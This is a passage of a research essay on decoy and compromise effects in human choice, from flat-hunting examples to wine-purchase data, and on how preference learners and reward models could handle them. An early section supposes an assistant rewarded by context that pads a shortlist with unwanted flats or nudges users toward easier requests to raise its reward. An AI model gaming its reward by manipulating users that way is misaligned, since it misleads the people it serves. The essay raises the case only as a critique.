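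Preferences also change over time and adapt to whatever is available, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system told to satisfy someone's preferences therefore needs some basis other than those preferences for deciding which ones to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose aiming at a standard for good assistants that the people affected should agree on. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the user understand it without pretending to know which option is better.

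They also warn against letting the reward depend on the context, which is an obvious compromise. A system that adds up its rewards across contexts has a reason to bring about the contexts that give the highest rewards, for instance by persuading users to ask for easier things. Tversky and Simonson's formula shows how this could happen with menus. Suppose an assistant draws up the shortlist and receives a reward equal to the value, on that menu, of the flat its user rents. Adding D raises the value of A by θ, because A gets a perfect score against it, and adding three such flats raises it by 3θ. The assistant would get the most reward by filling the list with flats that nobody wants, though its user would still rent the same flat.

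This is a strong objection to maximising constructed value, but a weaker one to consulting constructed preferences, since an assistant can respect a user's choice without trying to increase how good it looks. Moving to norms does not fully remove the menu's influence either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare responses for language model training mostly judge how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than saying what they want for themselves. But they are still comparing responses, so if an inferior response can make another look more helpful, the learned standard will contain the same kind of shift.

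### The influence of whoever builds the menu

The letting agents pose the most serious problem for the second view. If the preference for A is genuine because the tenant formed it while looking at A, B and D, the agent who added D helped to form it. A learner that copies the preference will also serve the agent's interests every time it later acts for the tenant.

The best reply is that no menu is free of influence. Somebody also chose to list only A and B, and choosing from that list forms a preference too. We should therefore ask who is shaping the preference and how. Slovic quotes advice he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who design surveys on the value of nature should work as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists looking for something already there. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who help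 patients choose a treatment. If patients form their preferences during the consultation, the doctor inevitably takes part, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

In the flats example, this means a learner could keep preferences formed on an honest list and discount those formed on a list that someone had arranged to steer the tenant. It would discount them because of the manipulation, without having to assume that the tenant really preferred B or was indifferent. This position is coherent but demanding. The learner needs a standard for acceptable influence that does not come from the choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. It also needs information about who put each option on the menu and why, which a record of options and choices does not contain.

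The two views still disagree about a decoy that is there by accident. If D is an ordinary flat that happens to be on the market, nobody has manipulated the tenant. Someone who holds the first view would remove D's influence anyway, while someone who holds the second would let the choice of A stand. The second view is reasonable for that one rental, because the tenant looked at what was available and chose. It is much less convincing as a guide to what the assistant should do next month, when D is gone and the tenant may weigh space against time again.

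## Third view: the menu carries information, and the shift is a sensible response to it

Someone choosing a flat rarely knows how much they will like living in it, because they have only a listing and perhaps a ten-minute visit to judge from. On the third view, people's values are stable but their estimates of how much they will like each option are uncertain, and the other options on the menu can improve those estimates. A person could then have a good reason to become more likely to choose A when D is added, even though their tastes haven't changed.

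### What A gains by beating D

Suppose the values of A, B and D to a chooser are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chooser cannot see the values, so A and B both have an expected value of 0. The chooser then learns only that A is better than D.

The gap between two such draws averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. Knowing which is better gives no information about their sum, so their midpoint still averages 0. A's expected value rises by half the average gap, to 1/√π or about 0.56, and D's falls to −0.56. The chooser has learned nothing about B, which stays at 0, so A is now the correct choice.

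Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, reach the same conclusion by counting. Three options drawn from the same distribution can be ranked in six equally likely orders. If the chooser knows that A is better than D, three orders remain: A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. A is above B in two of these, so the chance that A is better than B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This changes only the chooser's estimate of A, not its actual value.

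### Rough calculations and simple comparisons

Most people have some idea of what each option is worth, so Howes and colleagues built a fuller model in which each option is a gamble with probability p of winning an amount v.

1. The chooser estimates each gamble's value by multiplying p by v, with some random error.
2. The chooser compares the gambles one attribute at a time, noting which of each pair has the higher probability and which has the larger prize, or whether they are about equal. These comparisons are usually right.
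3. The chooser works out what each gamble is worth on average, given the estimates, the comparisons and the kinds of gamble that normally occur.
4. The chooser takes the gamble with the highest expected value.

In the third step, the researchers simulated at least a billion random sets of gambles and recorded the gambles' average true value for each combination of estimates and comparisons.

They then compared this chooser with one that used only the rough estimates. When the estimates contained no error, the two earned the same, because comparisons add no information to exact values. As the error grew, both earned less, but earnings fell less for the chooser that also used comparisons. This chooser showed a decoy effect whenever its estimates contained error, and the effect grew with the error.

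Howes and colleagues tested the model on a 1991 experiment by Douglas Wedell. Participants chose between an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15 and a decoy. In one set, the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both odds and payoff. In the other, it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble in both. About a fifth of the time, participants chose the first gamble in the first set and the second gamble in the other. After the researchers tuned three parameters, the model matched the choice rates to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly predicted no effect for a control decoy that was inferior to both gambles.

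Switching made little difference for Wedell's participants, because the two main gambles were worth $9.96 and $10.05. The benefit of using comparisons comes over many varied choices, in which one option is often much better than another.

The model also produces compromise and similarity effects. An option nearly identical to A takes choices from A because the chooser splits between two good substitutes. The evidence is mixed for "phantom" decoys, which are attractive options that people can see but not choose. If a phantom beats A, the model predicts that A's share will fall, because losing a comparison is evidence against A. One study of lotteries found this. But when Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell used consumer products, phantoms raised the share of the option they beat in four of five conditions in one experiment and two of five in another.

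The argument also requires the person to be uncertain about the options themselves. Someone who reads the exact figures for A and B may still be unsure how many minutes of commuting a square metre is worth, but comparing A with D cannot help with this, because A beats D whatever the answer is. The comparison can help someone who is unsure of the figures. After looking at twenty listings, for example, a person might remember that A was bigger and closer than D but not remember the figures for either.

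### Frogs and easy comparisons

Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, also explains context effects as the best response of someone with limited information, but starts from the fact that some comparisons are easier than others. It is easier to tell which of two triangles has the larger area when they have the same shape. In Natenzon's model, the Bayesian probit, the chooser initially believes that all the options come from the same population. The chooser then receives a noisy signal of each option's value and picks the option with the highest expected value given all the signals. Similar options have correlated errors, which partly cancel when the chooser compares them. With two options, this gives

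P(i over j) = Φ(√(p/2) × (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(1 − σᵢⱼ)),

where μ is an option's value, p is the precision of the signals, σᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two options, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the same difference in value, more similar options lead to fewer mistakes.

In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon (2016) applied the model to an experiment in which Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played male mating calls to female túngara frogs. The table shows the percentage of females that approached each call. D is the inferior call.

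| Calls played | Chose A | Chose B | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37 | 63 | – |
| B and D | – | 69 | 31 |
| A and D | 84 | – | 16 |
| A, B and D | 55 | 28 | 17 |
| A and B, with D present but unavailable | 61 | 39 | – |

The female frogs preferred call B to call A, but when call D was also available, they picked A about twice as often as B. They also chose A over D more reliably than B over D. In the model, this happens because A and D are very similar and therefore easy to compare. The model's estimated values are 1.96 for B, 0.45 for A and −0.57 for D, so B is the best mate on every menu. If these estimates are right, the frogs followed a sensible procedure that misled them about these calls. A learner that copied their choices from the full menu would copy the mistake, while one that fitted the model would still rank B first.

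The close fit is not strong evidence, because the model uses seven parameters to fit six independent percentages. Natenzon also fitted the model without the last row and then used it to predict that row. It predicted 61% for A, exactly as observed, while the best mix of fixed rankings predicted 42%. This prediction is more persuasive than the fit, although the menu in the last row is very similar to the one above it.

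### When inconsistency protects against noise

Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues showed in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016) that inconsistent choices can be beneficial even when the menu provides no new information. Their participants watched rapid sequences of values for several options and judged which option was better overall. At each moment, they tended to give less weight to whichever value was lower.

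Suppose one option has the values 4, 4 and 2 and another has 3, 3 and 3. The totals are 10 and 9. If the chooser compares the values in order and halves the lower one in each pair, the totals become 9 and 6. The gap grows from 1 to 3, so noise that enters after the chooser adds up the values is less likely to reverse the order. The drawback is that people may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X when all three have the same average. The researchers found such cycles, and also found that people with more of this late noise relied more on the shortcut. These experiments tested cycles rather than decoys, so they support the third view only indirectly.

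### What a menu can reveal about the world and about oneself

A menu can also provide information about the world. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak because he doubts the cooking is good. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he switches to steak because a kitchen that serves such dishes can probably cook a steak well. His tastes haven't changed, but he now expects a better steak.

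Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, suggests that shoppers also use the range of products to learn what they themselves want. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains that, on this account, people are unsure how much they value a given attribute but know better how their tastes compare with other people's. For example, a tenant who thinks they need an average amount of space may see flats of 40 and 60 square metres on a website and guess that the average renter wants about 50, which is equally far from both. Adding flat C, with 80 square metres, raises the guess to 60. This matches flat A, so the tenant now favours the middle option, which is a compromise effect.

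In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) measured how much people's inferences from the menu contribute to context effects. They asked participants to place the available products within the market's range of price and quality, then used the answers to predict the effect that inference alone would produce. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation between product categories. A learner that treated the whole shift as a response to information would therefore overstate the role of inference, at least for these products.

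A range of products is informative only if it reflects what people want. The economist Emir Kamenica showed in 2008 how this can happen in a market. Some customers know what suits them, and firms design their product lines partly for them, so less informed customers can learn from what is on sale. In experiments by Bertini and Wathieu, people were willing to pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. They explain this by proposing that people take a crowded range as a sign that other buyers care about small differences in quality.

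This kind of inference explains the compromise effect better than the decoy effect. A flat that nobody should want provides little evidence about what other tenants want. Natenzon also lists honeybees and slime moulds among the organisms that show decoy effects, and they almost certainly don't reason about product lines. The third view therefore relies mainly on noisy estimates to explain the decoy effect.

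### When a learner should copy the shift

On this view, a learner should estimate the person's stable values and treat the menu as part of the evidence the person had when choosing. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, does this with a learner based on the Howes model. In the simplest example, the person picks A only because it beat D. The choice is then evidence about how A compares with B only because it shows that A is better than D, which the learner may already know. A Bradley–Terry learner would wrongly count the choice as a separate win for A over B.

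When the learner acts for someone, it should reproduce the shift only if it shares that person's uncertainty. An assistant that knows nothing about the restaurant should also switch to steak when it hears about the snails. If it has read hundreds of reliable reviews, the snails should make little difference. An assistant that knows each flat's exact size and commute, and has a good estimate of how its user weighs the two, can ignore D, even if the user had good reason to be influenced by it, for instance because they could not remember all the figures.

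### Decoys planted by sellers

The example with normal distributions assumes that D could have turned out better than A. But a letting agent can plant D, writing its listing so that A is certain to beat it. A's win is then no evidence that A is good, and A's expected value should stay at 0. If the chooser initially thinks there is an even chance that D is planted, A's win lowers the chance that D is ordinary to one in three, because A always beats a planted D but beats an ordinary one only half the time. A's expected value then rises to 0.19 instead of 0.56. If agents usually plant decoys next to flats that are hard to let, D might even be a reason to avoid A.

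Howes and colleagues, like Natenzon, compare context effects to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three if the host knows where the prize is and avoids it. If the host opened a door at random and it happened to be empty, switching would make no difference. The right inference from a decoy likewise depends on how it got onto the menu.

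Sellers have good reason to exploit buyers who don't ask why an option is on the menu. In Kamenica's model, a firm may want to add an expensive product mainly to increase demand for its other products. *Competition for Context-Sensitive Consumers* (Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg, 2016) models retailers that attract customers with one product, then arrange the store so that naive customers switch to a more profitable one. These customers may be following a habit that works well when nobody has chosen the options to influence them.

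### Choosers who already know the options

If uncertainty causes the decoy effect, the effect should shrink as people learn more about A and B. We can model this in the first example by giving the chooser a noisy estimate of each and supposing that both estimates are 0. Learning that A beats D then raises A's expected value by 0.33 if the typical error is as large as the spread of values, but by only 0.03 if the error is a fifth of the spread. Someone who has lived in both flats should therefore hardly respond to D.

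Howes and colleagues cite experiments that fit this prediction, in which fuller descriptions of the attributes weakened the decoy effect. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain. People in a hurry should be less sure of their estimates and so rely more on D, but when Pettibone gave people between two and eight seconds to look at the options, the effects were weaker with less time. Howes and colleagues can reproduce this by assuming that hurry mainly disrupts the comparisons between attributes, and not the calculations. That may be true, but the model could have explained the opposite result if they had made the opposite assumption.

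Moral choices are a difficult case for this view, because people can know all the facts and still be unsure what matters more. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked people to choose between disaster rescue plans that used the same numbers as Wedell's gambles, and found nearly the same pattern of reversals. In further scenarios, some attributes had no agreed ranking, and differences in how individuals ranked them partly explained why the effect varied. This fits the idea that people respond to a decoy when they themselves see it as inferior. Hao and Lewis suggest that the reversals may come from a rational process with limited resources. But if the participants were unsure how to weigh moral considerations against each other, a decoy that was worse than A gave them no information about how to do so. An assistant with the same moral uncertainty would have no reason to copy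 the shift.

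## Fourth view: learn only what holds across menus

The first three views each depend on knowing why the shift happened. If a designer can't tell whether D caused an error, helped form a preference or provided useful information, they can have the learner treat the choice between A and B as undecided. The learner can still infer that people prefer A to D, as long as no menu reverses that preference.

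### Never chosen when the other is available

This position has an exact form in welfare economics. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call x "unambiguously chosen over" y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols,

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X) for every menu X that contains both x and y,

where C(X) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X. The full definition also covers other conditions that may affect a choice, such as the order of a list or the time of day.

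The definition doesn't mention true preferences, so it avoids the dispute over the inner rational agent. The relation it defines also never contradicts a choice, since it cannot rank x above y if someone has chosen y with x available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs, because any extra ranking would contradict a choice the person made.

The relation has no cycles. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above D and D above A, and someone had to choose from all three. They could not choose B when A is available, D when B is available, or A when D is available. That leaves nothing to choose, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

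This proof requires knowing what the person would choose from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel's example is someone who picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. If the data contain only these pairs, the relation has a cycle. If we then learn that the person picks a from all three, the relation still ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked. Reward models usually learn from pairs alone, so the relation built from their training data may contain cycles.

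### Two decoys and a missing ranking

Let E be the decoy for B described earlier, with 35 square metres and a 25-minute commute. Suppose a tenant chooses A from {A, B}, A from {A, B, D} and B from {A, B, E}.

| Pair | What the tenant chose when both were available | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | A | A above D |
| B and E | B | B above E |
| A and B | A twice, B once | None, because the choices conflict |
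| A and E | B | None, because the tenant chose neither |
| B and D | A | None, because the tenant chose neither |

Applied to these three menus alone, the definition would rank A above E and also E above A, because the tenant never chose either when both were available. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by assuming that we know the choice from every finite menu, including {A, E}. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) adds the condition that the person must have chosen x at least once when y was available. The table uses this version.

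On a list of A, B and D, the relation rules out D but keeps both A and B, even though the tenant chose A. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for this shopper, or the thirty jars may have overwhelmed them. The choices alone do not show which, so the relation keeps both options.

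### Leaving out menus that mislead

A designer can get a more complete ranking by excluding some menus. If we ignore the tenant's choice from {A, B, E}, the relation ranks A above B. Excluding a menu can therefore decide the outcome, so the designer needs a good reason to do it.

The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept is that the person misunderstood what was available, perhaps through a failure of attention or memory. Bernheim (2016) describes a woman who chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have taken the red box of apples if she had looked inside. Her choice is a mistake because she misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently. We can establish both facts without knowing her "true preferences".

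This test gives different results for different decoys. If D is a real flat and the tenant understands the listing, the designer keeps the menu. If D is a fake listing, the tenant thinks there are three flats to choose from when there are only two, which gives the designer grounds to exclude the menu.

Other criteria have worse problems. Trusting only choices between two options is simple, but it no longer rules out cycles. Ranking options by how often the person chooses them makes the result depend on how often each menu comes up, so A could win just because agents list D more often than E. Bernheim and Rangel add that someone may decide best under rare conditions.

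But a learner working with real data can't ignore frequencies altogether. If a tenant who nearly always prefers A to D clicks on D once by accident, the strict relation loses that ranking. A practical version has to tolerate some slips, and the designer has to decide how many.

### When each person chooses only once

Bernheim and Rangel's relation requires several choices from the same person, but a preference learner may have only one choice from each of many people. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what the learner can infer from such data. They use "frame" for anything that affects people's choices but not their preferences between the options, and their examples include an irrelevant alternative on the menu.

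Suppose a website randomly divides its users into two groups. It shows one group A, B and D, and the other A, B and E. Nobody picks a decoy, and 70% of the first group choose A, compared with 40% of the second. Goldin and Reck's method then works as follows:

1. Assume that the decoys never push anyone the wrong way, so anyone who chooses A alongside E would also choose A alongside D. This is 40% of people.
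2. By the same assumption, the 30% who choose B alongside D would also choose B alongside E.
3. Together, these 70% choose consistently. If their choices reflect their preferences, 40/70 of them, or 57%, prefer A.
4. The remaining 30% choose whichever flat the decoy favours, and the data do not show which one they prefer. The share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

The first assumption may be false, because some people might be put off A by seeing an inferior version of it. If we allow for this, the possible share of users who prefer A widens to between 10% and 100%.

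The method also shows which individual choices are informative. Under these assumptions, someone who chooses A when E is on the menu really prefers A. But of every 70 people who choose A when D is on the menu, 30 would have chosen B if they had seen E instead. A learner should therefore give more weight to a choice when the decoy steers people toward the other option.

Goldin and Reck tested their method on defaults rather than decoys. A large US company had switched from asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan to enrolling them unless they opted out, and enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. By the same calculation, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enrol.

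Estimating the other employees' preferences requires further assumptions. If they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 71% of them preferred to enrol. A model in which people override the default only when enough is at stake gives 56%. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks these employees have no relevant preference can stop at the figure for the consistent group, as the fourth view recommends. Even that figure may be wrong if people make the same mistake whatever the default is, such as giving too little weight to their retirement.

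### Acting on a partial ranking

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it ranks every pair except exact ties. A learner that leaves some pairs undecided can instead fit a separate set of scores for each frame and rank A above B only when A scores higher in every set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule is equivalent to their relation when every menu occurs under every frame and the choices under each frame fit a single set of scores.

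An assistant can then remove the options that the relation rules out and show the user the rest. From a list of A, B, D and E, our tenant's assistant would offer A and B. It could explain that A has more space and B a shorter commute, and leave the decision to the tenant.

The learner can also ask about another menu, but this fills only some gaps. Offering A and E together would probably settle that pair, because the tenant has not yet chosen either when both were available. More questions about A and B cannot produce a ranking under the strict relation, because the conflicting choices remain on record, but they can reveal a misunderstanding that justifies excluding one of the earlier menus. Asking about every menu is impractical, since n options give 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more, which is 11 menus for four flats and 1,013 for ten.

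Sometimes the assistant has to act without asking. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) describes a rule under which someone with incomplete preferences may choose any option that no other available option beats. This is reasonable for a single decision, but a series of such decisions can leave the person with a worse option than they started with. Suppose the assistant has reserved A for the tenant, switches to B because A and B are unranked, and later switches to D because B and D are unranked. The tenant now has D, which ranks below A. The assistant can avoid this by giving up a reservation only for a flat that the relation ranks higher.

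A partial ranking can also settle many decisions when prices differ. Bernheim's example is someone who accepts anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. We can conclude that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them without choosing an exact figure. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $50 a month more for A when D is listed, and up to $50 more for B when E is listed. If B is $80 cheaper, the tenant will choose B from either list, so the assistant can book it. It needs to ask only when the two rents are within $50.

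### Does judgement come back in?

Critics can object that deciding which menus mislead requires the kind of judgement this view was supposed to avoid. Someone must also decide what counts as the same option, as with the apples in Sen's example. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still matter if someone else made the choice. A flat's size would still matter, but whether D is on the list normally would not, so we can treat A as the same flat with or without D.

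Bernheim replies that analysts should state their reasons for excluding choices and base them on evidence, such as whether people can correctly answer factual questions about the options. Analysts can also repeat the analysis with different exclusions to see which conclusions change. In the tenant's case, A ranks above D whether or not we exclude the menu with E, but A ranks above B only if we exclude it.

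This is a good reply, but it shows only that the fourth view requires less judgement. Someone who wants to correct the tenant's choices has to decide which of them reveal the right trade-off between space and time. On the fourth view, a designer who has no evidence of a misunderstanding can leave the conflict unresolved. The designer still has to judge borderline cases, such as a tenant who may have forgotten some of the figures.

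### Does the relation leave too much undecided?

The other main objection is that the relation may rank too few pairs to be useful. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant have raised this concern, as have Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti. Switching to a model of how people choose may not solve the problem. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out that the ranking derived from a well-known model of limited attention can also be incomplete, even with data from many menus.

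Bouacida and Martin tested the objection on two sets of data. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose between plans that paid the same total in different instalments, using every possible menu from two sets of four plans. About half made choices that implied a cycle under the ordinary method, which counts x as preferred to y whenever someone chooses x with y available. For these students, the unambiguous relation still ranked 80% of pairs on average and narrowed each menu of two to four plans to about 1.3.

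The other data set covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people living alone. The ordinary method produced cycles for all of them. The unambiguous relation ranked 99% of the pairs of baskets that each person had bought, but it contained cycles for 19% of the shoppers, which can happen because the data did not include choices from every menu.

These results show that inconsistent people can still have mostly complete rankings, but neither data set was designed to test decoys. The averages also include many easy comparisons, while people are more likely to want an assistant's help with close ones. A letting agent can exploit a close comparison by adding the decoy E, which may lead the tenant to choose B once and so remove any earlier ranking of A above B. The assistant will not book B as a result, but it will have to ask the tenant. The tenant may still choose B if E is on the screen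 at that point, so the assistant should show A and B without E.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their relation may rank very few pairs of options when choices conflict severely, but they prove that it approaches an ordinary complete ranking as the inconsistencies shrink. In the rent example, if the decoys shifted what the tenant would pay by $5 instead of $50, the assistant would need to ask only when the rents were within $5 of each other.

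## How large the effects are in people, and where they fail to appear

The four views disagree about how large and dependable the effects are, whether stable evaluations underlie the shifting choices, and whether a learner can separate value from error. They also disagree about whether people endorse choices that a decoy has changed, and about what a learner loses by ignoring or copying the effects. Evidence can help answer these questions. We start with size because a shift of 20 percentage points would distort much of what a learner infers, while a shift of one point would seldom matter.

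### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) were the first to demonstrate the decoy effect, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Each option had two numerical attributes. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only 2% of choices went to the decoys.

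The gain depended on where the decoy was. The table shows the four types, with the $1.80 beer as the target in each example, and the average gain for each type across the product categories.

| Decoy | How it compares with the target | Average gain for the target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, rated 40 | Lower quality | 13 |
| $1.80, rated 30 | Much lower quality | 13 |
| $2.20, rated 40 | Lower quality and higher price | 8 |
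| $2.20, rated 50 | Higher price | 4 |

Making the decoy much worse did not strengthen the effect. A decoy that was worse on both attributes helped the target less than one that was worse on quality alone, perhaps because having to check two attributes made it harder for people to see that the target was better.

These figures compare different people, but 93 of the students also faced the same choices without the decoys two weeks later. Excluding the few cases in which someone had picked a decoy, they gave the same answer both times in 432 of 541 cases. In 69 cases they chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in 40 they did the opposite. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues think that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. But the 40 opposite switches also show how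 much people's choices vary for reasons unrelated to decoys, so a learner could not infer from one student's switch to the target that the decoy caused it.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger shifts among 372 marketing students. When they chose between two cars, 39% took the one with the smoother ride and higher fuel consumption. Its share rose to 62% when a decoy favoring it was added, and fell to 23% when the decoy favored the other car. Simonson also tested the compromise effect in five product categories and found that an option's share was, on average, 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. A calculator with 16 functions, for example, got 26% of choices as an extreme option and 48% as the middle one.

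The compromise effect appeared even when the extreme option was unavailable. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. When they also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one, but only 40% did when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours.

Simonson promised some students confidentiality and told others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. In the confidential group, an option's share was about 24 points higher when it had a decoy than when its rival had one. In the other group, the difference was 41 points. Expecting to give reasons made no clear difference to the compromise effect. These results support Slovic's idea that people look for choices they can justify, at least for decoys. The students who expected scrutiny also took longer over the questionnaire, which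 makes carelessness a less plausible explanation for the decoy effect. Simonson also cites two studies in which the decoy effect appeared even though participants played their chosen gamble for real money.

In Wedell's 1991 experiment, most people chose the same one of two gambles regardless of which had a decoy. When people did switch, about 75% of the switches went to the gamble with the decoy, where 50% would mean no effect. Hao and Lewis repeated the experiment with 150 students and found a weaker effect. In their study, 66% of switches went to the gamble with the decoy when the decoy was worse on one attribute, and 57% when it was worse on both. The 57% result was too uncertain to distinguish from 50%.

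### Pictures, words and tastes

In 2014 two groups of researchers questioned whether the decoy effect occurs outside such stylised problems. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) summarises their results. One of the groups, Frederick, Lee and Baskin, found the effect in four of five experiments that described the options with numbers. When they used pictures of fruit, verbal descriptions or drinks that people could taste, they found it only twice, and some decoys reduced the target's share.

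Yang and Lynn then tested 91 choice problems. They found a significant effect in 24% of the 37 problems that used only numbers, but in 4% of the 54 that used pictures or words. At the usual threshold for significance, 4% is no more than chance would produce. A small study can easily miss a shift of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. But if shifts of 20 points were common, Yang and Lynn should have found many more of them.

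Huber, Payne and Puto replied with a list of conditions that can weaken the effect, which Rath and colleagues summarise. People may already have a strong preference between the main options, fail to notice that the target is better than the decoy, differ in how much they care about each attribute, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Simonson suggested in his reply that an unattractive decoy can taint a target that resembles it.

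These are plausible reasons for a null result, and researchers can check some of them in advance, for instance by asking people to choose between the target and the decoy alone. But if they raise them only after an experiment fails, no failure can count against the effect. The replies also support an important part of the critics' case, because in everyday choices people often have a favourite, and it is often unclear whether one option is better than another in every respect.

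Brendl and colleagues later showed that the effect can occur when options are presented as pictures. Their olive oil bottles produced large shifts, as did several other images that let people see how much of something each option offered. In one experiment, participants picked a seat for a debate and wanted to be close to both speakers. Moving the decoy from left to right raised the share of the right-hand target from 40% to 58%. In another, participants compared photographs of different sizes and resolutions. The larger print's share was 57% when the decoy favored it and 28% when the decoy favored its rival.

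The decoy effect reversed when the options differed in colour, shape or style. About 2,000 people chose a logo for an imaginary company. A logo in one typeface won 55% of choices against the same logo in another typeface. Adding a badly spaced version of the first logo cut the original's share to 46%, although only 1.5% of those who saw the bad version chose it. Adding a distorted arrow sign likewise reduced the share of a well-drawn sign in the same colours from 40% to 32%.

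Brendl and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of comparison people can make. A bottle looks fuller beside a half-empty one, but a typeface has no amount that could look larger. People may instead group the good logo with the bad one and judge both less favourably, though Brendl and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping is speculation. They also say that other studies, including one by Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021), have rarely found the decoy effect with real objects or pictures of them.

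### In shops and on websites

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) report the largest test with real purchases. They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 loyalty-card holders at a British grocery chain. They took prices from the records and measured quality by the average rating on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They selected 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper, the other was rated higher, and customers bought the two about equally often.

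The records did not show what was on the shelves, so the researchers inferred each menu from the wines customers bought at the same store on the same day. They counted a wine as the target when it was cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on the menu, excluding its rival.

Customers split evenly when neither wine had this advantage. When the cheaper wine had it, its log-odds of being chosen rose by an estimated 0.08, which moves an even split to about 52/48. The estimated rise for the better-rated wine was 0.04, or about one percentage point. Devine and colleagues describe the overall effect as roughly a 1% change in preference. The effect grew with the proportion of other wines that the wine with the advantage beat. It was clear among people who seldom bought wine and small or absent among frequent buyers.

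This study measures how much ordinary differences in stock affect choices, not the effect of a carefully placed decoy. Every wine on an inferred menu had sold at least once that day, so a decoy that nobody wanted could not appear. Shoppers may also have overlooked some of the wines or disagreed with the ratings. The effects could therefore be much larger in a simple choice between three options, but the result suggests that they mostly disappear when shoppers choose from many products. Even a small effect can be worth money to a shop. Devine and colleagues estimate that a 1–2% shift towards more expensive wines would bring in about £19,000 over three months on the menus they studied.

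Field experiments on websites have given mixed results. A large one by Rafai and others, cited by Devine and colleagues, found no evidence of a decoy effect among recommended flights on a flight-comparison site. Kato and colleagues report a positive result from pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists monthly. A typical artist might offer a basic plan for 300 yen and one with more rewards for 500 yen. The decoy is a plan for 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan.

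The researchers emailed a random selection of artists, encouraging them to add such a plan. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added one, compared with 0.9% of the others. To estimate the effect of adding a decoy, the researchers attributed the whole difference in sales between the two groups to this difference in take-up. They found a significant increase only among artists with middling sales.

The size of the increase is unclear. Kato and colleagues report it as 5.7%, but their estimated effect on the logarithm of sales is 5.75. Taken literally, that would multiply sales by more than 300, which is not believable. The gain also came from more people subscribing rather than from subscribers paying more on average, whereas a decoy effect should move people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one. Some fans may also want to give their favourite artist 1,000 yen, and for them the expensive plan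 is not a decoy.

A separate comparison of 10,000 users fits the decoy effect better. Before one of two groups of artists added a decoy, users were equally likely to choose the better ordinary plan from either group. Afterwards, the odds of choosing that plan were about 70% higher in the group with the decoy. But the artists chose whether to add a decoy, so they may have changed other things at the same time.

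### Choices between other people's interests

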